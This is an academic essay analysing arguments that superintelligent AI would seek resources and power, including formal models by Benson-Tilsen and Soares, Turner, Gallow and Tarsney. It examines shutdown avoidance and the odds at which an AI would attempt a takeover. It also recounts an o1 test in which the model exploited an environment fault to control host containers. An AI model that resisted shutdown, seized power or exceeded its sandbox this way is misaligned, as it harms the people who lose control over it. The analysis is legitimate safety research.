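The model's universe consists of n regions. At each step, region i is in some state sᵢ, and the agent chooses an action for it. A fixed rule determines the region's next state from its present state and the action. The agent also has a stock of resources, which it divides among the regions or holds in reserve. The actions available in a region depend on the resources assigned to it. Another rule, the resource transition, determines how much the agent gets back, which can be more or less than it put in. The agent adds this to its reserve for the next step. Resources can include tools and technologies. The model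 can also represent space travel, by making a region unresponsive until the agent spends the resources needed to reach it.

When the agent halts, it scores the final state of the universe by adding up a separate score for each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent always follows the plan with the highest total utility. If Uᵢ is the same for every state of region i, the agent is indifferent to that region and acts there only to increase utility in other regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are mainly interested in what happens when people live in such a region.

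In the model, an action is null if it yields no new resources for the agent. The name is a little misleading, because an action that completely rearranges a region is still null if the agent gains no resources from it, while an action that collects a surplus without harming anyone is non-null. The theorems are therefore about extracting resources, which usually does harm but doesn't have to.

A cheap lunch is a plan for one region that may borrow from the agent's stock, returns everything it borrows, and yields something extra at least once. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that borrows nothing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, since they take energy to make and later return it. But their formal definition requires every step to return what it used, so the panels qualify only if a single step is long enough to cover both making them and recovering the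 energy. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plan for the other regions if it borrows only what that plan leaves unused.

By Theorem 1, an agent that is indifferent to region i has some optimal plan that includes a non-null action there, provided that a cheap lunch in the region is compatible with an optimal plan. Adding the lunch takes nothing away from the regions the agent cares about, so total utility stays the same. This shows only that the agent might take the resources, because a plan that leaves the region alone could be just as good.

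Theorem 2 says when the agent certainly would. Let u be the highest utility it can get from the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose that a compatible cheap lunch in region i would supply everything extra that the agent needs for some plan b in the other regions, and that

U(b) > u

If an agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, but can extract resources there that would let it score higher elsewhere, then every optimal plan includes acting in that region. A plan that extracts nothing there is limited to the best score the agent can get elsewhere without those resources. The region itself contributes the same score either way, so a plan that extracts the resources and uses them elsewhere has a higher total.

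Theorem 3 lets the agent care about region i to some extent. Let Δuᵢ be the difference between the best and worst scores the region could have. Then the conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds as long as

U(b) > u + Δuᵢ

because even the worst possible damage to region i would cost the agent less than it gained elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that these proofs are easy and will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The condition U(b) > u is premise 2 in symbols, so Theorem 2 assumes that the extra resources would help and shows that a perfect maximiser would then take them. The model is therefore better evidence that an agent would take useful resources than that resources are useful, a claim that still depends on the arguments of Omohundro, Bostrom and Tarsney. The model also assumes that an agent would pursue whatever would help it. Thorstad insists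 on separating what would help an agent from what it would pursue, both for real agents and for later power-seeking theorems based on reinforcement learning (training by reward).

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world, the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of ones, weighted by how much it cares about each region.

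Suppose an agent faces two regions, H and K, with four bits each. It does not care about H. K starts as four zeros, and each bit the agent turns into a one is worth one point. The agent starts with no energy.

| Plan | Bits burned in H | Bits burned in K | Ones in K at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave H alone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Burn half of H | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Burn all of H | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If the agent leaves H alone, it has to burn two bits of K to get the energy to change the other two. Burning a bit of H is a free lunch because it needs no initial energy. So u is 2, the best plan scores 4, and by Theorem 2 every optimal plan burns something in H. Here the agent burns all of H, because that is the only way to get four ones in K.

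Theorem 3 proves interference only while 4 is greater than 2 + Δu, where Δu is the agent's stake in H, so the proof no longer holds once that stake reaches 2 points. If each bit set to one in H is worth w points, the stake is 4w and reaches 2 when w is 0.5. At that value, the agent cares half as much about a bit in H as about a bit in K.

The agent's behaviour beyond that point depends on H's starting state. If H starts as four ones, leaving it alone scores 2 + 4w and burning it all scores 4, so the agent leaves it alone when w is above 0.5. If H starts as four zeros, the agent still burns all of it when w is 0.9, because untouched zeros are worth nothing to it. When w is above 1, it burns K instead and uses the energy to turn every bit of H into a one. Either way, anyone who lived in H and liked it as it was would be worse off.

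Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent does not leave H alone, whatever its values are. This is slightly too strong. In the case with four ones, H survives because it already looks the way the agent wants. They think this is unlikely for human regions, since human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

Some critics, including the physicist Frank Tipler, have argued that a superintelligence would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant elsewhere, but abundance protects H only if extra ones are worth less and less to the agent. If each one is worth a point and K has four billion zeros instead of four, leaving H alone produces two billion ones and burning it produces two billion and two. The gain is still 2 points, so the agent would have to care about H exactly as much as before. If the agent's utility from K were instead the square root of the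 number of ones, the gain from burning H would be about 0.59 points with the small K and only about 0.00002 with the large one, so a very slight concern for H could be enough to save it.

### Assumptions behind the theorems

In the Bit Universe, an agent gives up nothing to take resources. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares was executive director, includes the condition that the resources must be useful enough to outweigh what the agent gives up to extract them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the Earth's resources easily meet this condition. They cite estimates that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter.

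On those figures, the living matter holds as much energy as about ten days of sunlight on the same land. That would be valuable to an AI with a few power stations but tiny for an agent with a Dyson swarm, since the Sun gives off about as much energy in 40 microseconds as all the living matter on the Earth's land contains. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that a small gain is still worth having unless getting it uses more resources than it yields, which seems right. But the theorems assume that the agent gets back all the resources it uses. A war that destroyed some of its machines would not meet that condition, and neither would a plan that used machines it needed elsewhere. The model also lets the agent trade as long as trade yields more than force.

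The model also does not predict when the agent would take the Earth's resources. Only the final state counts towards the agent's score, so the agent gains nothing by hurrying and could leave the human region until last.

Tarsney objects that the model makes special assumptions about how regions change and produce resources, which limits what it can show about agents in general. The additive utility function, for example, rules out an agent that wants K to be an accurate portrait of whatever lives in H, since the value of K would then depend on H. However, the proof of Theorem 2 works without full additivity, as long as the state of region i doesn't affect the agent's score, however complicated the agent's preferences about the other regions are.

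The model may be too optimistic in one respect because it treats regions as separate. An action in K can affect the human region, H, only by changing the agent's stock of resources, so pollution and waste heat never spread from K to H. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that real physics has no such boundaries. An agent that took nothing from the human region could still make it unlivable through its actions nearby.

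The agent is the only one in the model who makes decisions. The people in H can resist only if the fixed rule for their region already includes their resistance, and the agent knows that rule perfectly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that they can cover several agents only by assuming that the main agent has general methods for predicting what will happen in a region, whether or not it contains other agents. This assumption is reasonable for a superintelligence dealing with much weaker neighbours, but much less so when a rival is just as capable, because each side's best move then depends on what it expects the other to do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest extending the model to such cases but do not do so.

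The agent is also a perfect planner, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares say is close to assuming it is omniscient. The model therefore leaves out one of the most plausible uses of resources, which is acquiring computers to think with. An agent that already knows the best plan doesn't need them, but a real agent might want them badly, even one that cares only about its home planet, as in Bostrom's example. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect that a model of limited agents could reveal new convergent goals of this kind. They are confident that a powerful enough system that only approximated a perfect planner would strip a region of its resources if it could work out how, but they say their model cannot show when a limited agent would start to do this.

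## Whether a useful resource would in fact be pursued

The perfect planner in Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model takes any resource that raises its score. People don't pursue everything they would find useful, and it is not obvious that a superintelligence would. Premise 3 therefore needs an argument that a superintelligence would pursue the resources it finds useful, and philosophers have recently tested the main arguments for this.

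### Three claims of increasing strength

Thorstad separates three claims. Goal Realization is about what would help an agent, Goal Pursuit is about what it would seek, and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about whether it would go far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Goal Pursuit is harder to establish than Goal Realization because it is about agents, and an agent's goals can conflict. For example, Thorstad's concern for other people keeps him from robbing a bank. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is harder still to establish because it depends on how far the agent would go. Thorstad does pursue money, in that he hopes to be paid every month, but few people go as far as robbing a bank. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people would not enjoy it.

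An expected-utility maximiser's scruples can be part of its utility function, just as concern for a region can be in Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model. So even an agent that never passes up a chance to raise its expected utility may leave a useful resource alone. Whether it does depends on how much it cares about the things it would damage, compared with how much it would gain.

Joe Carlsmith's six-step argument for AI catastrophe depends on this comparison. Carlsmith, whom Tarsney quotes, writes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". That claim supports his step from AI systems having the wrong aims to their seeking power over humans. It also supports his view that safe systems will be hard to build, since power would help an agent achieve nearly all useful goals.

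Thorstad replies that an AI can have the wrong aims without having dangerous ones. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but not dangerous. To be dangerous, an AI would have to care far too little about humans losing control, or have some other goal that it could satisfy on a scale large enough to outweigh its concern for humans.

Swamping is a particular worry with resources. Suppose an AI values human control of the Earth at a million points and each tonne of iron it turns into paperclips at one point. It would leave people in charge if disempowering them gained it less than a million tonnes of iron. But the Earth contains about 2 × 10²¹ tonnes, and an AI able to use it all would gain far more than the million points it lost. Its concern for people would therefore protect them only while it was too weak to take much of that iron.

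Training can produce unintended goals. One agent learned to open chests with keys, and when researchers put it in a place full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that such agents are very simple, and expects errors of this kind to become rarer as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He may be right, but a rarer error can do more harm if a more powerful system makes it. His argument does show that anyone who asserts Catastrophic Goal Pursuit has to say how badly training will fail, not just that it will be imperfect.

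### The power-seeking theorem

Other researchers have tried to derive power-seeking mathematically, without first settling how training works. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that move between a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as it can over time. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, where the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, represents the agent's patience.

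The paper's main example is a small map on which an agent can go left, go right or shut down. Shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. Going right leads to a room with two spots, and the agent can settle in either. Going left also leads to a room with two spots, but the agent can settle in only one of them, and if it visits the other it must come straight back. It can never return from either room to the start.

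Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the largest discounted total of rewards the agent can get starting in state s, and R(s) is its reward for being in s, which it can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If we draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A spot in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, because the agent can settle in whichever spot has the higher reward, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. The resting spot in the left-hand room has a power of about 0.58 for a very patient agent, because the agent can be in the other spot only every second step.

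A state with more power is better on average, but that doesn't tell us how many goals would lead an agent to choose it. To answer this, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and count its permutations, which are all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. Suppose an agent is so patient that it cares only about where it ends up, which can be shutdown or either of the two spots on the right. The rewards to assign among these three states are 10, 5 and 0.

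| Shutdown | Right, spot A | Right, spot B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Go right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Go right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Go right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Go right |

Four of the six permutations make going right the better choice, and the result would be the same for any three different numbers. The general proof pairs permutations with each other. Suppose the possibilities on one side of a fork include a relabelled copy of those on the other side. Swapping the labels then pairs each permutation in which the smaller side is better with one in which the larger side is better, so the smaller side can never be better in a majority of permutations. This holds for every reward function, so the theorem doesn't depend on any view about which goals are likely. Because a shutdown state leads nowhere else, very patient optimal agents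 tend to avoid it.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that if the larger side contains n separate copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many permutations favour the larger side. With one shutdown state and a thousand other states to settle in, a thousand permutations would favour staying on for every one that favoured shutting down.

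Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers others. They also describe an environment in which going to a more powerful state is a wasteful detour for most reward functions. Such cases arise because power is an average across goals, so a few goals that gain enormously can raise it even though most lose a little.

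### Does the count predict anything?

Thorstad's first objection is that Turner and colleagues' result about resistance to shutdown does not explain why an AI would try to disempower humanity. If an AI were already trying to do so, its resistance to shutdown would make it harder to stop. But an agent that wanted to keep its options open might even prefer to leave people alone, because it could no longer trade or work with them once they were gone.

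This seems right about what the theorem covers. Taking resources can close off options as well as open them. An agent that melts down a city to build a rocket can reach new places, but it loses every future in which the city still stands. The theorem applies only if the futures the agent gains include a relabelled copy of the ones it loses, and nobody has shown that this is generally true of taking resources.

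Thorstad also describes how engineers could reverse the count. They could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent could move freely between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland has a thousand states and the right-hand room has two, the permutations favour Dreamland by 500 to 1. Defenders can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case the danger has an easy remedy. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would care very little whether it was counting 41 sheep or 42, but then counting the states on each side of a fork is a poor way to predict where an agent will go.

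A defender could reply that Dreamland would have to run on a physical computer. An agent outside could build a similar computer and do many other things too, so the real world will always contain more states than Dreamland. That may rule out the easy remedy, but the argument from counting states still fails, because most of the additional states would differ only in details that few goals would be about, such as the position of a grain of sand.

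The third objection is that the share of permutations with a given result is not the probability of that result. Thorstad imagines meeting an old woman at a road crossing. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 permutations of these values, 18 put a crime at the top. But he did not have a three-in-four chance of growing up to be a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list would not have made that more likely, because the process that gave him his values did not pick a permutation at random. Thorstad expects that a superintelligence with a reasonable, though imperfect, capacity to learn values would not get its values at random either.

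Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some permutations more likely than others. But they add that it may be hard to find permutations that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Turner and Tadepalli bring the theorem closer to real training by dropping the assumption that agents are optimal. They require only that the process producing the agent be retargetable, which roughly means that whenever its settings lead to one kind of outcome, rearranging them would lead to the other kind. Suppose a program has a dial numbered from 1 to 6 and chooses death only when the dial is at 1. This program is retargetable, and five of its six settings lead to survival. A program that always chooses death is not retargetable, because no setting changes its choice.

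Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items from dangerous rooms. An older learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, whichever items the researchers reward. A better explorer takes the key in the first room if keys are worth more, and leaves to find a sword if swords are worth more. They speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can teach many different tasks.

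This answers the complaint that the theorem covers only perfect maximisers, but not Thorstad's objection. Even if most possible settings of a training process would produce an AI that seeks resources, developers do not choose the settings at random. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results are no cause for concern if the AI shares human interests. To forecast from these results that an AI would seek resources, someone would have to show that training tends to produce goals developers did not intend, and that these goals are spread widely over the possible ones.

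### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

Assuming that an AI's goals are random would give the defenders what they need. Gallow makes this assumption for the sake of argument in *Instrumental Divergence* and asks which choices the AI would then be likely to make.

Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would be useful from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get resources at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so we cannot know what would be costly for a superintelligence without knowing its desires.

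This answer is only partly convincing. If better machinery lets an agent mine a tonne of iron with half the energy, the agent has more energy left for other uses, whatever its goal. But some drawbacks of acquiring a resource depend on the goal. Gallow imagines an agent whose only aim is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Building a better computer or a bigger lorry first would delay the milk, however few resources that took.

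Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assigns each possible history of the world a number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. He assumes that this number has the same expected value for every history, is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below that value, and is independent of the numbers for other histories. It follows that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, even if one is to seize the world's power stations and the other is to dance the Macarena.

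When Sia has more than two options, Gallow finds three biases that make some kinds of choice more likely than others. If the numbers are also assumed to follow a bell curve, Sia favours plans that leave less to chance. A plan with one certain result is worth a single random number, which could be very high or very low. A plan that could lead to any of four histories with equal probability is worth the average of four random numbers, which varies only half as much. The plan whose value varies more is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses among three plans with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

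Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and later choose between two prizes, or change them so that it is certain to choose the first. Keeping them lets it choose the better of two histories, while changing them leaves only one. If we draw the values of all three histories at random in the same way, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three.

The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize and stop, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes, the first has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so it will probably wait. Gallow finds this bias both in agents that commit to a plan at the start and in agents that decide afresh each day.

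Gallow leaves acquiring resources off his list because he finds no general connection between it and any of these biases. He sees no reason to think it leaves less to chance. Better technology and a more powerful mind may leave more to chance, since Sia can't predict what it will do once it has them. Getting rid of humans could also leave Sia with fewer choices, because people constantly force new decisions on an agent.

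The bias towards later choices can make Sia more likely to risk its survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six risk of death, and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing can lead to more choices, so the bias favours it. Gallow adds that a bias towards an outcome need not make it probable. People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

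### Actions that make later actions more effective

One reader of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper that Gallow posted online, objected that his decision problems include no action meant to put the agent in a better position later. The reader imagined a world described by a thousand numbers, which an agent can edit over a million steps. An ordinary edit changes one number by 0.01, but if the agent spends its first step improving its technology, each later edit can change a number by 0.1. The reader expected most randomly chosen goals to favour improving the technology first.

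Gallow replied that his proof still held, and that any particular plan that begins with better technology has only an even chance of beating any particular plan that does not. The reader accepted this but said the question should be whether the best of all the plans begins with better technology, which could be true for nearly every goal even though any two particular plans are evenly matched. The reader seems right that these are different questions, but the answer to the second depends on one of Gallow's assumptions.

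Suppose an agent starts at zero on a line and has three moves. Each move normally takes it one place left or right, but it can use the first move to get a machine that makes the other two moves ten places long. With the machine it can reach 20 or −20, instead of 3 or −3, so an agent that wants to get as far right as possible and one that wants to get as far left as possible would both take it.

Now suppose we give each possible sequence of moves its own random number, as in Gallow's set-up. There are eight sequences without the machine and four with it, so the best sequence includes the machine only one time in three. Moving farther no longer helps, because distant places are no more likely to be good than near ones.

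The disagreement therefore depends on whether an agent values similar histories similarly. Gallow's assumptions rule this out, and two readers of the draft objected to them for that reason. Under his assumptions, Sia is as likely to value two histories very differently when they differ by one misplaced atom as when they differ by a whole galaxy. Real goals are rarely like this. The pi machine values a thousand and one digits slightly more than a thousand, and any goal that a person could describe or train into a machine would have some pattern of this kind. We can therefore learn little from Gallow's theorems about the agents that anyone is likely to build.

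Defenders of premise 3 who use this objection assume that goals have a pattern. They then have to say which pattern, because it affects the result. For example, an agent that wants to stand exactly one place to the right of zero has no use for the machine, which would carry it too far. Another reader of the draft argued that the only non-arbitrary way to weigh possible goals is by how often real training methods produce them. Gallow similarly concludes that we need less speculation and more empirical work on what future AI systems will desire, if they desire anything.

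### Tarsney's middle position

Tarsney looks for results that hold without Gallow's assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent of one another. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and each path through the tree ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. He calls a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery, and compares the agent's options by the lotteries it can still bring about after taking each one.

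Tarsney treats the agent's utility function as random and assumes only that swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely, that we cannot rule out any range of utility functions in advance, and that there is no chance the agent is indifferent between all outcomes.

He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two options as the less powerful one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful option, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Which strength holds depends on what "more powerful" means.

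| Option X gives more power than option Y if | Convergence |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | Strict |
| X lets the agent adjust any of Y's lotteries slightly in every direction | Absolute |
| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| X lets the agent adjust a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries slightly in every direction | Strict |

The second row is the one that supports premise 2, because it covers resources that help with any project. Thorstad's point that permutations are not probabilities doesn't apply to it. If an option lets an agent improve on every lottery it could otherwise have, the agent gains by its own standards, so we don't need to consider what it would have done with different goals. The relabelled versions are more like Turner and colleagues' count, and show only which choice is more common among random agents.

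Real choices rarely meet the conditions in the first two rows, so those rows are rarely useful for forecasting. Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what a random agent is likely to choose.

His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 25%, leaving each of the others with a chance of about 8%.

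An easily pleased agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible prefers option A, because A guarantees that it can avoid the terrible one. A hard-to-please agent that values only one outcome prefers option B, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict both choices. Which option a random agent is more likely to take depends on whether agents are generally easy or hard to please, and Tarsney's three assumptions do not determine that.

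### When absolute power is within reach

No option is better for an expected-utility maximiser than absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The hard-to-please agent would gain a great deal from it, because it could have the only outcome it wants. The easy-to-please agent would do just as well with it as with option A. Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, so he expects instrumental convergence to predict more when an agent has a good chance of getting such power.

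How good the chance must be depends on what the agent would have otherwise. Let the agent's best outcome have utility 1 and its worst utility 0. Suppose it expects utility s if it does not try to take power and f if it tries and fails. If p is its chance of success, trying is worthwhile when

p > (s − f)/(1 − f)

Suppose the two agents from Tarsney's proof already have their preferred options, and failure would give either of them its worst outcome. The hard-to-please agent expects 0.25 if it does nothing, so it tries to take power if its chance of success is above 25%. The easy-to-please agent can have utility 1 without trying, so it has no reason to take any risk. If an agent would lose nothing by failing (s = f), even a tiny chance of success is enough. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might be in roughly that position.

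A first superintelligence could have an unusually high chance of succeeding if it tried to take power, since it might have no rival of similar ability. A wide range of goals would then favour trying, except mainly for agents that already expected to do almost as well without power. In a world with many strong agents, where even the strongest could not hope for absolute power and trying for it was dangerous, we could infer much less about what agents would do from the fact that power is useful. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough to worry about. He thinks it would be more informative to know how likely a superintelligence is to seek power when it has a limited chance of success and a lot to lose, but nobody can calculate that without a well-founded view of how it would get its goals.

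An agent might also dislike the act of seeking power, as many people do. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should think it just as likely to enjoy seeking power, so agents could still tend to seek power overall. But developers know what goals they are aiming for and can try to train this dislike into a system. Whether they succeed again depends on the training.

One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody is worse off for it. Conflict begins when agents want incompatible things and will not give way. This is a real possibility with matter and energy, since two agents cannot both use the same iron, but how serious the conflict would be depends on how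 much each agent wants.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid weighing goals altogether. It treats the possibility that humans will override an agent as a disadvantage to that agent, whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the resulting incentive from assumptions about the agent's persistence. But it concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size gives only "an incentive, not a prediction".

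That concession is fair if premise 3 is a claim about intelligent agents in general. Many goals would give an agent some reason to acquire resources, and designers should not assume that reason is absent just because they didn't build it in. But the agent's other concerns, or the risks and other drawbacks of acquiring resources, can outweigh it. The premise comes closest to predicting what an agent will do when the agent can probably win, cares little about the people in its way, and has goals that keep benefiting from more matter and energy.

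## Goals that need only a limited amount

Many goals are satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources achieves them fully, or so nearly that more would add almost nothing. The pi machine's goal is not satiable, because every extra processor helps. If superintelligences mostly had satiable goals and the amounts needed were small, premise 3 would be false.

### Four ways to run out of uses

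An agent may have a goal that it can fully meet, such as making 32 paperclips. Its utility may have an upper bound that it approaches but never reaches. Its utility may also grow without bound, but so slowly that each doubling of resources adds about the same small amount. Or the goal may cover only a limited time or region. An agent that cares only about the next ten years can't use anything more than five light-years away, because sending a machine there and getting something back would take more than ten years even at the speed of light. Alpha Centauri is the only other star system that close.

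In the table, R is the agent's resources, and the agent now has one unit. The last column gives the minimum chance of success at which it would risk that unit to get a billion units, if failure would leave it with nothing.

| Goal | Utility | With 1 unit | With a billion units | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (linear) | R | 1 | 1,000,000,000 | One in a billion |
| Steeply diminishing returns | log₂(1 + R) | 1 | 29.9 | 3.3% |
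| Only 10 units can arrive before the deadline | R, up to 10 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Upper bound | 1 − e^(−R) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 63% |
| Target needing 1 unit | R, up to 1 | 1 | 1 | Never worthwhile |

The last column allows comparison between agents, whose utilities are not on a common scale. Diminishing returns offer less protection than one might expect. The Sun gives off about 7 × 10¹⁵ times as much power as data centres use. An agent with logarithmic utility that controlled all the data centres would risk them for the Sun's whole output, given a 2% chance of success.

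A limit also has to be low to help anyone else, because an agent satisfied with one solar system is still a problem if it wants ours.

### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom doubts that an agent with a limited goal, such as making 32 paperclips, would stop once it reached the target. It couldn't be quite certain that it had counted correctly or that every clip met the specification, so it could keep acquiring resources to test them again. Each test would add less certainty than the one before, but an expected-utility maximiser would continue as long as no other action had higher expected utility. Bostrom limits this claim to cases where acquiring the resources has "no relevant cost" to the agent.

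Even a tiny risk from testing can give the agent a reason to stop. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the clips, each test finds and fixes 90% of any remaining errors, and each test has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the clips. The first test raises the chance of success by about 0.9 percentage points and the second by about 0.09. The fifth would raise it by slightly less than one in a million, which is smaller than the chance of ruining the clips, so the agent stops after four. If each test were a million times less likely to ruin the clips, the agent would stop after ten.

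Defence could use far more resources than testing, as in the example of the machine that keeps building fortresses around its button. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, from the online resources for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with anything to protect until the end of time has reason to prepare even for distant aliens. Suppose the paperclip agent's chance of eventually losing its clips is 1% divided by the number of planets it has turned into defences, and each extra planet adds a one-in-a-trillion risk of disaster. The agent would stop at about 100,000 planets, or at 100 if the added risk were one in a million. A small risk from each extra planet therefore ensures that the agent eventually stops, but it may use up the Earth first.

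If people can fight back, taking their land may be the most dangerous way to get iron, which gives the agent a reason to mine asteroids instead. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent would start on Earth because it would already be there. They also argue that it might see people as a threat, since people could build a rival superintelligence. That would give it a reason to disarm people even if it had no use for their iron.

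### Impatience

Impatience alone would not make Bostrom's agent stop expanding, because a delay reduces by the same factor the present value of what a future probe would use up and what it would gain. But impatience does affect how much the agent would risk now. Suppose the agent halves the value of anything for each century it has to wait, and its probes spread at constant speed through evenly scattered matter. Then 99% of the present value of everything it will ever acquire comes from the first 1,200 years, and less than one part in 10²⁶ comes from after year 10,000. The agent therefore has almost no reason to start a dangerous war today to win other galaxies. But it does have a reason to take the closest matter quickly, which is bad for its neighbours, whereas a patient agent could leave the Earth until last.

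### Goals with many parts

A real AI may well have many preferences, only some of which can be fully satisfied. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a person who wants enough oxygen and also wants to improve the world. Oxygen is easy to get, but the wish to improve the world keeps the person from ever being fully satisfied. They conclude that one unsatisfied preference is enough to make an AI want all the universe's remaining resources, and that an AI with messy goals is more likely to have such a preference.

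This is convincing for resources that the AI can take without risk. When taking them is risky, it matters how fast the unsatisfied part of the AI's utility grows. Suppose an AI safely holds ten units and has the bounded utility from the table, plus a very weak preference for more. If the weak preference adds R/1,000,000, a billion units would be worth an extra 1,000 points, and the AI would risk everything it has for a 0.1% chance of getting them. If it adds log₂(1 + R)/1,000,000, a billion units would be worth only an extra 0.00003 points, and the AI would take the gamble only if its chance of success were above 99.99%. Neither AI is ever fully satisfied, but the second would be much less dangerous to people who could put up some resistance.

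### The easygoing superintelligence

In MIRI's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky gives three reasons not to rely on a superintelligence using a few gigawatts and then stopping. The essay is mainly about whether a superintelligence would leave the Earth its half-billionth of the Sun's light.

One reason is that companies have a commercial incentive to keep building AIs. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or some other company would continue.

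This is a good argument against expecting lazy AIs, but a hard-working AI can have limited wants. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, gives the example of hedge fund traders, most of whom are cautious with their own money but take more risks with the fund's because their bonuses are designed to encourage it. Companies want an AI that works hard for customers, and they gain nothing if it also wants the solar system for itself.

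Yudkowsky also argues that training on hard problems selects for persistence. His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, which had to break into a program as a security test. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test environment. The model searched the network, found a second fault that let it control the host machine's containers, and started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the secret it was looking for. Yudkowsky compares the model to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without emotion because doing so is part of a general search for ways to win. A version that let opponents have a pawn or two would be more complicated to build.

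The example is good evidence of persistence, which can lead a system to take resources that its developers never meant it to have. It is weaker evidence that a system would seek unlimited resources, because the model had a target it could meet. Similarly, Stockfish does not try to capture more pawns after checkmate. A persistent agent with a small goal could do a lot of damage while pursuing it, but would not necessarily need vast resources afterwards.

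Yudkowsky's more technical reason is that an agent content with "enough" may still build a maximiser. Stuart Armstrong made this argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Armstrong defines a satisficer as an agent that stops looking for better plans once its expected utility reaches some threshold. A maximiser with the same utility function will do at least as well, so a satisficer can easily reach its threshold by becoming one.

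One of Armstrong's readers gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally wants an expected total of at least nine paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can turn down to get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total is 8.5, which is too low. If she first makes herself a maximiser, she will turn down the nine, which raises her expected total to nine.

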